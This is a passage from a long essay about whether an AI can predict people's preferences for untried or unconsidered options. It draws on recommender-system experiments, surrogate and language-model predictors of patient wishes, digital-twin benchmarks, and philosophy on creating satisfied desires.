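| Offering a trial | The price of a sample and perhaps an unpleasant minute | Whether she likes an untried option | Usually with food, but not with a tattoo or an addictive drug |
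| Waiting | Whatever she would have enjoyed in the meantime | Nothing, unless she comes across the option herself | Yes, if the option will still be there later |

One question is enough for the peanuts, but for durian the AI has to ask the right one. If it asks "Do you like durian?", she may not have a preference about the taste to report. She can answer "Would you like to try some?" from the curiosity and disgust she feels now. With an option she has never conceived of, the AI must first explain what it is, and a poor explanation may put her off something she would have liked.

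An AI should give more weight to how easily the shopper can undo a trial than to its own confidence that she will like it. It can offer her a spoonful of durian even if it thinks she has only a 10% chance of liking it, but being 90% sure she would love a tattoo isn't enough reason to book the appointment. For many large choices, she can try a smaller, reversible version first, such as renting a cottage for a month before selling her flat. Even a spoonful isn't entirely reversible if the first taste helps to form her liking, so she should also choose where and how she tries it.

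Waiting does little harm when the option will come round again, as durian does every season. But if a job offer expires on Friday and the assistant keeps quiet about it until she has formed a preference about jobs of that kind, it has turned the offer down for her. It should tell her today, even if it is nearly certain that she will say no.

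## Whether recommender systems reveal tastes or create them

Recommender systems choose which videos, songs, articles and products people see. They constantly show people options they have never considered, mostly without asking, and record what happens next. Suppose a video app starts showing the shopper clips of people eating durian, and a month later she watches them every evening and has bought a durian herself. The app may have found a taste she already had or given her a new one, and its record of her viewing would look the same either way.

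To tell whether a recommender reveals a taste or creates it, a study must choose at random who sees an item, because recommenders normally show things to people who were likely to enjoy them anyway. It must also ask people beforehand how much they expect to like the item. Finally, it must measure how much they like it after the recommendations have stopped, because until then their behaviour partly reflects what the system shows them.

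The earlier durian experiment would work here too, with a month of recommendations for half the people instead of enthusiastic friends. Everyone would still eat the same plain piece at the end. What people expected beforehand would help explain any difference between the two halves. Someone who tried durian because the recommendations raised her hopes would have learned something from them, or thought she had, whereas someone who still expected to hate it may have eaten it only because it was there.

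The shopper may watch more durian clips simply because they are at the top of her screen, so a rise in consumption alone does not show that the recommender revealed a taste or created one.

### What the largest tests measure

Companies run the largest experiments, and these mostly track what people use. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week test at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. Each group saw more titles from one category, such as unscripted shows, in place of some others. Randomising what users saw helps to estimate how far recommendations redirect viewing. But an increase in viewing doesn't establish that tastes changed, because someone who watches more unscripted shows when they fill her screen may go back to dramas when the test ends.

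Several recent studies say that their tests were too short to show a change of taste. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) reports that when the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten personalised part of its online service, people read more varied articles and relied less on the most popular ones, but it notes that the 34-day test gave readers' interests little time to change. *Breaking the Loop* (2026) compares ways of getting YouTube Music to recommend newer and less familiar songs, and says that its two-week tests could not show whether listeners' repertoires grew in the long run.

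*Impatient Bandits* (2025) tracks people for longer, counting the minutes they listen to a podcast and the days they return to it in the 60 days after they discover it through a recommendation. Someone who returns on 30 of those days probably enjoys the podcast, but she may also be listening out of habit or because the app keeps suggesting it.

Recommendations may change people's attitudes less easily than they change what people watch. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, manipulating video recommendations to imitate the "filter bubbles" that many writers blame for political polarization. They found limited effects. But people watched for only 23 minutes on average before answering the surveys, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic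 experiments on YouTube*, and political opinions differ from tastes in videos.

### Information about the item

A recommendation can affect people by giving them information. If that is all it does, then after the system is switched off, people should keep what they learned and like a recommended item as much as if they had found it themselves.

The best test of this comes from MovieLens, a noncommercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, followed more than 1,000 of its users for six months. For each person, they took the 750 films the site was most likely to recommend and divided them at random into three groups. The site recommended films from the first group. It didn't recommend films from the second, but asked people how good they expected some of them to be, which at least brought those films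 to mind. It asked the same about films in the first group, before and after recommending them. It left the third group alone.

People watched 1.2% of the films that the site neither asked about nor recommended. Asking about a film raised this to 1.4%, and recommending it raised it to 3.0%, so bringing a film to mind explains little of the effect of recommending it. Recommending a film also raised the rate at which people opened its details page from 1.2% to about 5.7%, while asking about it made no difference.

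When people were unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expectations closer to the site's prediction. The measured shift probably understates the real one, because the site could ask again only about films people still hadn't watched, and those whose expectations rose most had often watched the film by then. A revised version, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Goncalves and colleagues, 2024), adds that information mattered most for less experienced users.

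These results fit the discovery view well, though people mostly discovered facts about films. Someone who loves slow detective stories and learns that a film is one can derive a preference for it from what she already likes, much as the shopper does with the cheaper peanuts. The middle position therefore explains the results as well as the discovery view does.

The site also shows people its predicted rating, so their expectations in the experiment might have moved towards that number even if it was wrong. A researcher could check this by comparing what people expected with how much they liked the film afterwards. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) makes this easier, since it contains people's expected ratings for unseen films, how certain they were, and a log of everything the site recommended to them. The comparison would still not show what people like once the recommendations stop.

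In a large online experiment, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2025), in *Beyond the Stars*, found that average ratings helped people choose when everyone agreed on which product was better. When tastes varied, average ratings didn't help, but filtered ratings and personal recommendations did. Tastes vary for durian, so the shopper would learn very little from a four-star average of ratings by people who love it and people who can't bear it.

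Accurate experiences can also mislead people about their own tastes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (2026) is a theoretical paper about people who learn their tastes from what they consume. If a system always serves two things together, people can't tell which of them they enjoy. Someone who has only eaten durian with sweetened coconut rice may rate durian highly, then rate it lower after eating it alone. Her rating changes, as it would under the construction view, even though her tastes stayed the same and she drew sensible conclusions each time. A change in ratings alone therefore doesn't show that a preference was constructed. The paper finds that people learn most when they try one good at a time, which an assistant could easily arrange.

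### The effect of a displayed score

Many systems show a prediction of how much the user will like something. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, tested in 2011 whether such scores influence the ratings people give. They showed 206 people the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Some of them also saw a made-up prediction that they would give it either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5. The average ratings, all given straight after viewing, were:

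| When people saw the prediction | Predicted 1.5 | Predicted 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |

People who saw no prediction rated the episode 3.22. The experimenters assigned the predicted scores at random, so a high score carried no information about the episode or the viewer, and the difference in ratings can't have come from the scores revealing tastes the viewers already had.

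But it may not be a new liking either. A score that people saw after watching can't have changed how much they laughed, yet it moved their ratings about as much as a score seen beforehand. (Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of timing.) The score seems mainly to have changed how people turned their enjoyment into a number, as random digits did when students priced unpleasant noises. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013), a later account of the experiments, describes viewers' preference ratings as malleable, which is a safer claim than that the preferences themselves are malleable.

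When the experimenters described the system as an early version still under test, high and low predictions no longer made a significant difference to people's ratings. In a second experiment, 197 people watched shows chosen by a working recommender. Adding 1.5 points to its prediction raised their ratings and subtracting 1.5 lowered them, but ratings were almost the same whether people saw the unaltered prediction or none. In a third, 61 people rated jokes, and each point added to or subtracted from the prediction moved their ratings by about 0.35 points.

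If a score affects only the reported number, the effect should disappear when people rate the item again without seeing a score. Adomavicius and colleagues describe earlier research that gives some support for this. People who rated films a second time were highly consistent when they saw no prediction, but moved towards an altered prediction when they saw one. If scores change enjoyment itself, a difference should remain after a second viewing with no score on the screen, but none of the three experiments included such a viewing. However, ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, a talk abstract from the same line of research, says that displayed recommendations shift what people will pay as well as their ratings.

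### Repeated exposure, other people and habit

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed that people come to like things more just by encountering them repeatedly. This "mere exposure effect" is the most direct way for a recommender to create a taste. If it occurs, people who saw an item often should still like it more than people who saw it less often, even after the system is switched off, at least until the familiarity fades. On the information account, once people know what an item is like, seeing it again should not make them like it more.

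Many online results are consistent with mere exposure but aren't good evidence for it. Huang, Ji and Lin (2025), in *Algorithms vs. Peers*, studied 2.1 million users of the Chinese app WeChat for two weeks. The odds of a user clicking on an article were about half as high if they hadn't clicked on that topic in the previous month. Huang and colleagues point out that familiarity could explain this, but so could people seeking out what already interests them. Someone who reads about football every day may have grown to like it by reading about it, or may have liked it first.

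*Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2022) measured attitudes to electronic music after recommendations had stopped. The researchers recruited 110 people in southern Europe who didn't particularly know or like the genre. After a four-week wait, participants received a mix of electronic music every weekday for four weeks. A randomly chosen half got more varied mixes than the rest. Participants filled in a questionnaire about the genre at the start, every week while they were listening, and again four weeks after the last mix.

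Listeners became more open to electronic music, and Porcaro and colleagues conclude that the variety of the music contributed to this. The recommendations also seem to have weakened both positive and negative associations with the genre. Mere exposure alone would probably have made attitudes more favourable, not moved them towards the middle from both sides. The change looks more like people losing stereotypes as they found out what the genre contains. But people who give an extreme answer once often give a milder one later, whatever happens in between. Everyone in the study received electronic music, so there was no comparison group to show how far attitudes would have moved without it.

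Longer studies would need such a group even more, because tastes change even without an experiment. The University of Gothenburg's *We get less favourite songs as we age* describes an analysis of more than 542 million plays that found people's listening keeps changing throughout life.

People may need to encounter some things several times before they like them. Samsun Knight, a researcher at the University of Toronto's business school, imagines an algorithm controlling all music discovery in 1978. It tries early hip-hop on fans of disco and funk, who don't like it immediately, so it stops recommending hip-hop before they have heard enough to love it. The algorithm correctly predicts that these fans won't be interested, but they stay uninterested partly because it stopped recommending hip-hop. Knight's argument is theoretical. PsyPost's *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment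 boring, new research suggests* reports that in Knight's model a small amount of randomness tends to make users more satisfied in the long run.

It's unclear whether the disco fans would be discovering a taste or acquiring one. Repeated listening might teach them to hear rhythms and rhymes they had missed, or it might simply make hip-hop familiar. To find out, researchers could play them good and bad hip-hop equally often. If the fans were learning to hear more in the music, they should come to like the good songs much more than the bad ones, whereas familiarity alone should make them like both more.

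Other people can influence taste too. When WeChat showed which friends had liked an article, the share of clicked articles on topics new to the reader rose by 0.68%, compared with the same kind of article without the friends' names. Choosing articles by algorithm instead raised it by 2.82%. People might click because a friend's like is a sign that the article is good, or only because they want to fit in. They should still enjoy such articles without the names in the first case, but lose interest in the second.

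The Music Lab experiment, published in 2006, suggests that social influence can do much more than inform people. According to *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), it showed how small social cues can cascade into arbitrary market outcomes. If the cues had only helped people find songs they would have liked anyway, the outcomes should not have been arbitrary. But a song can become a hit without its listeners liking it more than the songs they passed over.

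Habit can keep people using something without changing how much they like it. After the recommender system is switched off, someone with a habit should keep watching for a while out of routine, then gradually stop, and might say throughout that the videos were only all right. Researchers who measure minutes watched can easily mistake this habit for a taste.

### How a recommender learns from its own effects

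A recommender learns from what people click on, but people can click only on what it shows them. Suppose a user would click on one in ten clips about durian and one in ten about cherimoya. The app shows her 90 clips about durian and 10 about cherimoya, so she clicks on nine durian clips and one cherimoya clip. If the app counted only clicks, it would infer a strong preference for durian and show her even more of it. Its designers can fix this by dividing clicks by clips shown, which gives 10% for each fruit.

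That correction no longer works once the clips have changed her. Suppose seeing 90 of them makes durian familiar, and her click rate rises to 20% for durian but stays at 10% for cherimoya. Someone who had always preferred durian clips would produce the same figures. If the app treats them as a record of the tastes she arrived with, it will mistake a preference it created for one she already had. It will then show her more durian clips, and her clicks on those will seem to confirm the error. Keeping track of dates helps only a little, because her click rate would also climb from 10% to 20% if she were finding out that she had liked the clips all along.

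A viewer's own learning can reinforce the cycle. Aridor and colleagues found evidence that watching a film also teaches people about similar films, though a recommendation alone did not. If she watches a Korean thriller because the site suggested it and enjoys it, she may choose three more on her own. The site caused that run of thrillers, but her choices may still reflect a taste she really had.

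Displayed scores create a similar problem. Suppose she would give a show 3 out of 5 if she saw no prediction, but the system predicts 4. If her rating moves by 0.35 points for each point of error, as it did on average with the jokes, she will give 3.35. The system then appears to be off by 0.65 instead of 1, and it stores 3.35 as her taste. The error would shrink away if she kept rating the show, since she would give about 3.12 after seeing 3.35, but people seldom rate the same show twice. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, warn that these distorted ratings contaminate the system's later inputs and give it an inaccurate picture of people's preferences.

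Researchers often study such loops with simulated users. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that the results of simulations depend heavily on modelling choices. A simulation will show recommenders changing users' tastes if its programmer built in the assumption that exposure changes them.

### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

The loop can also hide a taste. If an app initially predicts that someone dislikes celebrity videos, it rarely shows her any, so she has few chances to prove the prediction wrong. Luo and colleagues argue that an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms accidentally broke such a loop.

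For a week in 2022, the platform promoted short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. It chose 10% of its users at random and, between 1 and 5 a.m., raised the ranking of these videos for them until one appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group saw one of the videos, compared with 2% of the second.

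The campaign backfired. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the boost, and total use was 2.18% higher. Luo and colleagues estimate that one clip, usually under thirty seconds long, nearly doubled late-night use among people who saw a reminder only because of the boost. After the boost ended, total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

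They argue that the reminders revealed a hidden demand for celebrity videos, and that the recommender learned from people's responses to the clips and changed what it showed them afterwards. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos, such as games and anime, did take up a larger share of the feeds, while music and books took up a smaller one. People also watched more of what the app recommended in almost every category, which suggests that it was choosing better videos for them.

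This is good evidence that the recommender learned something, but weaker evidence about what it learned. Over the following eight weeks, the share of games in people's recommendations was 3.89% higher than in the other group, while the share of celebrity entertainment was only 0.58% higher, which is odd if the app had found a hidden taste for celebrities. Luo and colleagues expected the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos, since the app would have been least sure about those people's tastes. The averages follow that pattern, but the differences between this group and people who had seen the most celebrity videos weren't statistically significant.

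Luo and colleagues reject habit as an explanation because they think habit would make people repeat their old viewing patterns. But people can also form new habits. The effect on late-night use outlasted the effect on total use, as one would expect if a week of staying up late had made some people more likely to do it again.

Most importantly, the recommender kept running after the campaign. If the reminders had given people a new interest in entertainment videos, and the app had then fed it, the data could look much the same. To check for this, the platform would have had to give both groups an identical, unpersonalised feed for a while and ask how much they enjoyed it. Luo and colleagues say the effect on users' welfare remains an open question.

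### Which effects are discovery and which are creation

The table shows how far the most informative studies meet the three conditions.

| Study | Randomised what people saw? | Asked about expectations or attitudes first? | Measured liking after recommendations stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aridor and colleagues, films | Yes | Yes, film by film | No |
| Luo and colleagues, short videos | Yes | No | No, only use, with the recommender still on |
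| Huang and colleagues, articles | Yes | No, only past clicks | No |
| Adomavicius and colleagues, television and jokes | Only the displayed score | No | No, ratings given at once |
| Porcaro and colleagues, electronic music | Only how varied the music was | Yes, for the genre | Yes, four weeks later |

The MovieLens results look most like people discovering tastes they already had. People were more likely to watch a film after a recommendation gave them information about it, and the information changed their expectations most when they had been unsure. This supports inferring preferences for films whose appeal a person can judge from a description, but gives less support to inferring whether someone would like durian, because a description can't convey its taste.

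Displayed scores clearly do more than reveal tastes, because even random scores raise or lower the ratings people give. The effect seems to be mostly on the ratings rather than on the tastes themselves. An AI that learns from ratings should therefore record which scores people saw before rating, and would do better to collect some ratings without showing a score.

The lasting effects matter most for the shopper, but the data can't yet show whether they come from discovering existing tastes, creating new ones or both. These effects include the weeks of extra viewing after the sleep reminders, the greater openness to electronic music and the preference for familiar topics on WeChat. An AI that finds a year of durian clips in her viewing history can reasonably infer that she will watch another, but not that she liked durian before the first one, especially if an AI chose the clips.

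The missing study would not be very hard to run. MovieLens already asks people what they expect of films they haven't seen and randomises which ones it recommends. It would also have to stop recommending a type of film to one group for a month or two, then get people from both groups to watch the same new film of that type and rate it without seeing a predicted rating.

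## How well unconsidered preferences can be predicted

Accuracy figures for predicted preferences mean little without a baseline, and some predictors that sound impressive barely beat theirs. Suppose 40% of the people who try durian like it. An assistant that tells everyone they won't like it is right 60% of the time without knowing anything about them. An assistant that studies each customer and is right 65% of the time improves on that by only five percentage points.

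### People's forecasts of their own feelings

The shopper is the obvious person to ask. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who have studied such forecasts since the 1990s, found that people usually know whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant, but overestimate how strongly they will feel about it and for how long. For example, academics expected to be miserable for years if their university refused them a permanent job, but those who had been refused one were about as happy as those who had got one. Wilson and Gilbert think people focus on the event and overlook the rest of their lives, and don't foresee how quickly they will come to terms with bad news. Other psychologists think the studies exaggerate the error, because experimenters often asked people to predict their feelings about one event and later asked how happy they were in general.

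In 2009 Gilbert, Wilson and two colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a man. Some saw his profile and photograph, while others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. Those who learned of the other woman's experience predicted more accurately, though people expected the opposite. Another person's reaction is therefore a useful baseline for judging an AI's predictions. An assistant that has read years of a shopper's messages ought to predict better than one that just passes on what the last customer thought.

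The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that a person can't value some experiences in advance. The standard theory of rational choice requires her to assign a value to each possible outcome. Sometimes that value depends on what the outcome is like to live through, which she can't know beforehand if it is unlike anything she has experienced. One of Paul's examples is tasting durian for the first time. Becoming a parent is a bigger one, because it may also change what she cares about, and then she has to decide whether her present or her later preferences should count.

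People usually have some evidence to go on, though. Someone who has enjoyed red, green and purple grapes can reasonably expect to enjoy a yellow one. Durian is harder to predict from past experience, but other people's reports can help. If the shopper learns that seven in ten people with tastes like hers love it, she can give it a value without knowing what it tastes like. Paul answers that such figures describe how other people react, and that someone who bases a major life choice on them is no longer choosing from her own point of view. That is a serious worry when the choice is whether to have a child, but it seems much less serious when the shopper only wants to know whether she will enjoy a spoonful of fruit.

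Paul's argument limits an AI less than it limits a person who has never tasted durian, because the AI needs to know only how she will react to the taste, not what the taste is like.

### Relatives choosing for patients

Doctors often need to know what an unconscious patient would want in a situation the patient may never have considered. In most US states they turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) combines the results of 16 studies of how accurately surrogates predict those choices. Researchers described hypothetical situations, such as a stroke followed by a long coma, to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said what treatment they would want, and the surrogates separately predicted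 their answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that ignores who the patient is. It predicts that everyone wants life-saving treatment if the treatment offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that otherwise nobody does. They could test the rule only on some of the scenarios, which were probably easier than the rest. In those scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates were right 78.4% of the time.

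High agreement can also be misleading when most patients give the same answer. In the stroke scenarios of *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 surrogates matched their patients' answers 76.5% of the time overall. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, they matched 96% of the time, but 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so always answering "yes" would have been more accurate. When the question was whether the patient would rather join a standard clinical trial than take the drug, the surrogates matched 74% of the time, while always answering "no" would have matched 78.5%. Kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from −0.02 to 0.18 across the four scenarios.

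It is unclear whether discussing treatment beforehand helps surrogates predict a patient's wishes. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit from prior discussion or from letting patients choose their own surrogate. *I Wish I Knew* cites research on couples in which planning ahead did not predict how accurately people reported their partner's wishes. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review in which median agreement was 71%, includes one study in which prior discussion was associated with better predictions and another in which surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient talk about values.

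### Personalised predictors of patient preferences

If a crude rule can predict a patient's choices as well as a relative can, a better rule might do more good. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* credits Annette Rid and David Wendler with the first formal proposal for a "Patient Preference Predictor", in 2014. They proposed surveying many people about hypothetical treatments, then using facts such as a patient's age, education and religion to predict what that patient would choose. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* sets out a common objection that treatment should depend on the patient's own values, not on what similar people tend to want.

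In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed to meet this objection by training a language model on material from the individual patient, such as emails, health records, social media posts or answers to questions about values. They describe S, a 26-year-old in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A model trained on her own writing might predict that she would, even if data on other young women suggested otherwise.

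Some critics object that a machine can't appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that we don't ask this of relatives. If a surrogate remembers from a recent conversation what the patient wanted, doctors will act on it even if the surrogate never understood why. This reply works when the conversation was about the treatment in question, because the surrogate is reporting a preference the patient had formed. But the predictor is most useful for questions the patient never answered, where there is no stated preference to report.

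Predictions from personal data also rely on statistics about other people. A language model learns from other people's writing which attitudes tend to go together, and S's emails help it work out which of those people she resembles. How the prediction connects to S matters more. If she once wrote that she would rather die than live without recognising her family, a refusal of tube feeding follows fairly directly from something she cared about, as the middle position requires. A refusal predicted from her age and her taste in films may be just as accurate, but it only describes what people like her would choose.

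Patients may also care how others work out their wishes, and some would hate having a computer go through their old posts. Earp and colleagues suggest making the predictor voluntary and letting people choose which data it may use. They cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want.

In 2024 nobody had built such a predictor. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have since built a similar prototype, with an average accuracy of up to 70.6%. That is close to the 68% for relatives, but the stroke study shows that such figures depend heavily on the scenarios. Nobody can fully check a prediction about a real patient, because a patient who never recovers can't confirm it and one who does may have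 changed. The paper also reports a suggestion from two commentators that would partly avoid this problem, which is that the model could draft a person's instructions while she is still well enough to correct them.

### Language models standing in for individuals

Researchers have tested personalised models more thoroughly outside medicine. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interview 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each. They gave a language model each transcript and asked it to answer surveys as that person. On the General Social Survey, a US survey of attitudes, the model matched 68.85% of people's answers, compared with 27% for random guessing. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer 81.25% of the time. The model therefore matched people's answers about 85% as well as they did themselves,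 compared with 71% for a model given only basic demographic facts. In economic games played for real money, the interviews did not significantly improve predictions over demographics alone.

Many of those survey questions are about subjects people already have opinions on, such as religion and public policy. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing unconsidered options. It reports 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, on people who had earlier answered more than 500 questions. A language model received each person's earlier answers and predicted the new ones. The researchers scored accuracy by how far each prediction was from the person's answer, so a prediction of 6 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833 if the person answers 5. They also measured how well the predictions tracked differences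 between people.

| What the predictor had | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random guesses | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers made its predictions hardly more accurate than giving it demographic facts, though the answers did help it tell people apart. Its predictions were also closer to the answers it would have given without any personal information than to the person's real answers. The patient predictor could likewise have a lot of information about S and still mostly give its default answer.

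Even a weak correlation can be useful. In the durian example, suppose an assistant picks out 40% of customers as likely to enjoy the fruit, and its picks correlate with their real reactions at 0.2. Its overall accuracy is 61.6%, barely above the 60% it would get by predicting that everyone will hate durian. Yet 52% of the people it picks will like the fruit, compared with 32% of the rest. This difference justifies offering the first group a spoonful, but not ordering any of them a whole fruit.

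The models also seem to miss some of the ways people construct preferences. Peng and colleagues' simulated people did not show the compromise effect, which draws shoppers to the medium pillow because it is in the middle, or favor a product more when a clearly worse one was beside it. They behaved more rationally than the people they simulated. Such a model may therefore mispredict a shopper whose choice depends on what else is on the shelf.

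Newer models have not clearly improved on these results. Peng and colleagues tested several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall than the older GPT-4.1, though there are stronger models now. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tests whether models can predict people's answers to personality questionnaires from their writing, warns that a low average error isn't evidence that a model is predicting individuals. In many of its tests, the models' predictions stayed close to the population average or to the model's own default answer.

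*Agentic-Priors* (2026) suggests using a language model only for a starting estimate of what someone will choose, which a statistical method then updates as the person makes real choices. It compares this with asking the model directly what the person will choose, on seven sets of choices that include transport and consumer goods. Asking directly was never significantly better and was up to 18 percentage points less accurate. In the earlier worked example, the AI's designers set the starting chance that the person would love X at 50%. A language model could supply a more informed starting estimate, as long as the person's own choices could then correct it.

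### Carrying over the right feature

To predict a new choice from old ones, an AI has to work out what the old ones had in common. Suppose a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain the options, and by coincidence they are all family doctors. An assistant could conclude that she wants clear explanations or that she wants family doctors, and it would recommend different specialists depending on which it concluded.

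The *Deep Value Benchmark* tests whether a language model predicts a user's choices from the user's values or from stylistic preferences. The experimenters first show the model up to 40 choices by a user who always prefers, for example, an AI that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The value and the style predict these choices equally well. The experimenters then pair harm avoidance with informal writing and fairness with formal writing, and ask the model which option the user would choose. If it picks the harm-avoiding option, it has followed the value.

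The nine models followed the value 30% of the time on average, and usually followed the style instead. Picking at random would follow the value 50% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest rate, at 40%, and GPT-4.1 had a rate of 24%. Seeing more examples made almost no difference. Telling the models to go by the deeper value raised the average to 33%, while having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

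These scores aren't purely error rates, because the user's choices fit both explanations and some people may really care about formal writing. The benchmark's designers accept that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. Still, an assistant that usually puts tone before harm is likely to misjudge new options when the stakes are high. The models correctly identified the values behind the options when told which values to look for, so they seem to have trouble spotting the value behind a series of choices. All nine models came out in April 2025 or earlier, and there seem to be no published scores for 2026 models, so the 0.30 figure is not a measure of current assistants.

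Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, got more encouraging results with options the AI had not seen in training. They gave a learning program feedback on 25 short descriptions of morally relevant actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, then had it choose among 25 others without feedback. The program generalised using a language model's judgements of which actions were similar. The closer those judgements were to people's, the better it did on the unseen actions. In a simulated version, the program did worse with very poor similarity judgements than when it learned about each action separately.

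Wynn and colleagues repeated the test for ten kinds of judgement, including honesty and fairness, but the ratings were averages over 20 people. The test therefore shows how well a program can learn widely shared values, not one person's. Human-like similarity judgements brought a significant benefit on unseen actions for every kind of judgement except how difficult an action would be. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty varies so much from person to person, as liking for durian also does.

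### What a correct prediction leaves open

As the dead wire case showed, correctly predicting that the shopper will like durian doesn't establish that she already likes it. The same distinction applies to patients. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that doctors should act on the answer. Neither requires the patient to have decided anything before losing consciousness, so a predictor could be accurate and useful to doctors even if S had never formed a preference about tube feeding. Its supporters would still need to explain why a decision she never made should bind her doctors.

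People may form some preferences only when asked, which also affects how to read the accuracy figures. In Park and colleagues' study, nearly a fifth of people's answers changed within two weeks. Some people may have changed their minds or ticked the wrong box, but others probably had no settled view. A model that correctly predicts an answer from one of these people has predicted only what that person will say that day. Likewise, some patients in the hospital scenarios may have first considered the question when the researchers asked it, so a relative who guessed wrong had not necessarily missed something about the patient.

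### Unnoticed, untried and unconceived options

None of these studies compares the three kinds of option directly, but forecasts should be most accurate for unnoticed ones. To predict that she would prefer the cheaper peanuts, the AI needs only the price and some assurance that the packets are otherwise the same. Its most likely mistake is the one the *Deep Value Benchmark* tests for. If every packet she has bought was both cheap and red, the AI may look for red packets instead of cheap ones.

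Preferences for untried options should be harder to predict, some much more so than others. A new kind of grape is easy because the shopper has eaten so many grapes. Durian is difficult because people's reactions to it differ so widely and its smell misleads her about the taste. For durian, an AI's prediction should at least be more accurate than one based on the share of people who like the fruit, and preferably more accurate than one based on the share among people with similar tastes. Beating the shopper's own forecast is not enough, because that forecast may be badly wrong.

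For unconceived options, there may be no baseline to compare predictions against. Before anyone had built a motion-sensing controller, no players could report on using one, and there was no data on how many people liked it. The tests above don't show how well an AI can predict preferences for such options. The actions in Wynn and colleagues' experiment were new to the program, and many of Peng and colleagues' questions were new to the people answering them, but everyone involved could understand them. An AI could reason that people who enjoy tennis might enjoy swinging a controller, though it would be hard to say how much confidence that inference deserves. Once fifty people have played with a prototype, their reactions give the AI a first baseline, and the controller is only an untried option for everyone else.

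## Whether an AI may count a liking it would itself bring about

An assistant that predicts what people will like will usually act on its predictions, and doing so can make them come true. Suppose it knows that a shopper will love durian if it arranges for her to try it, and that otherwise she will keep avoiding it. Better predictions can't settle whether her future liking gives the assistant a reason to arrange the tasting.

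John Rawls objected that people who judge lives by satisfied desires must be ready to abandon their attachments and loyalties whenever new ones promise more satisfaction overall. The philosopher Brian Barry replied in 1989 that what matters is satisfying the wants people actually have. One can be "in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires". Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, calls this the reactive view. On the opposite, proactive view, giving someone a new desire and satisfying it makes her better off.

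When an AI buys the shopper the cheaper peanuts, it satisfies a desire she already has. If she will want durian only after tasting it, an AI that arranges for her to taste it creates a new desire and satisfies it.

### New dishes, drugs and a red tree

Introducing a friend to a dish or hobby they come to love seems to do them a favour. Dietz takes this example from Heathwood and adds an argument from symmetry. Giving someone a desire that will go unsatisfied seems to harm them, so it would be odd if giving them one that will be satisfied did not benefit them.

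Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, imagines someone who likes Japanese food and has never eaten Burmese food, but who would want Burmese food much more strongly if she tried it. Yu thinks she has at least some self-interested reason to try it. The example is meant to challenge Dale Dorsey's view that a person has such a reason only if the act would promote something she wants independently of doing it. Dorsey could reply that she already wants good food, and that the Burmese meal is a way to get it. So the example shows that trying the food is good for her, but it doesn't show as clearly that the new desire makes it good.

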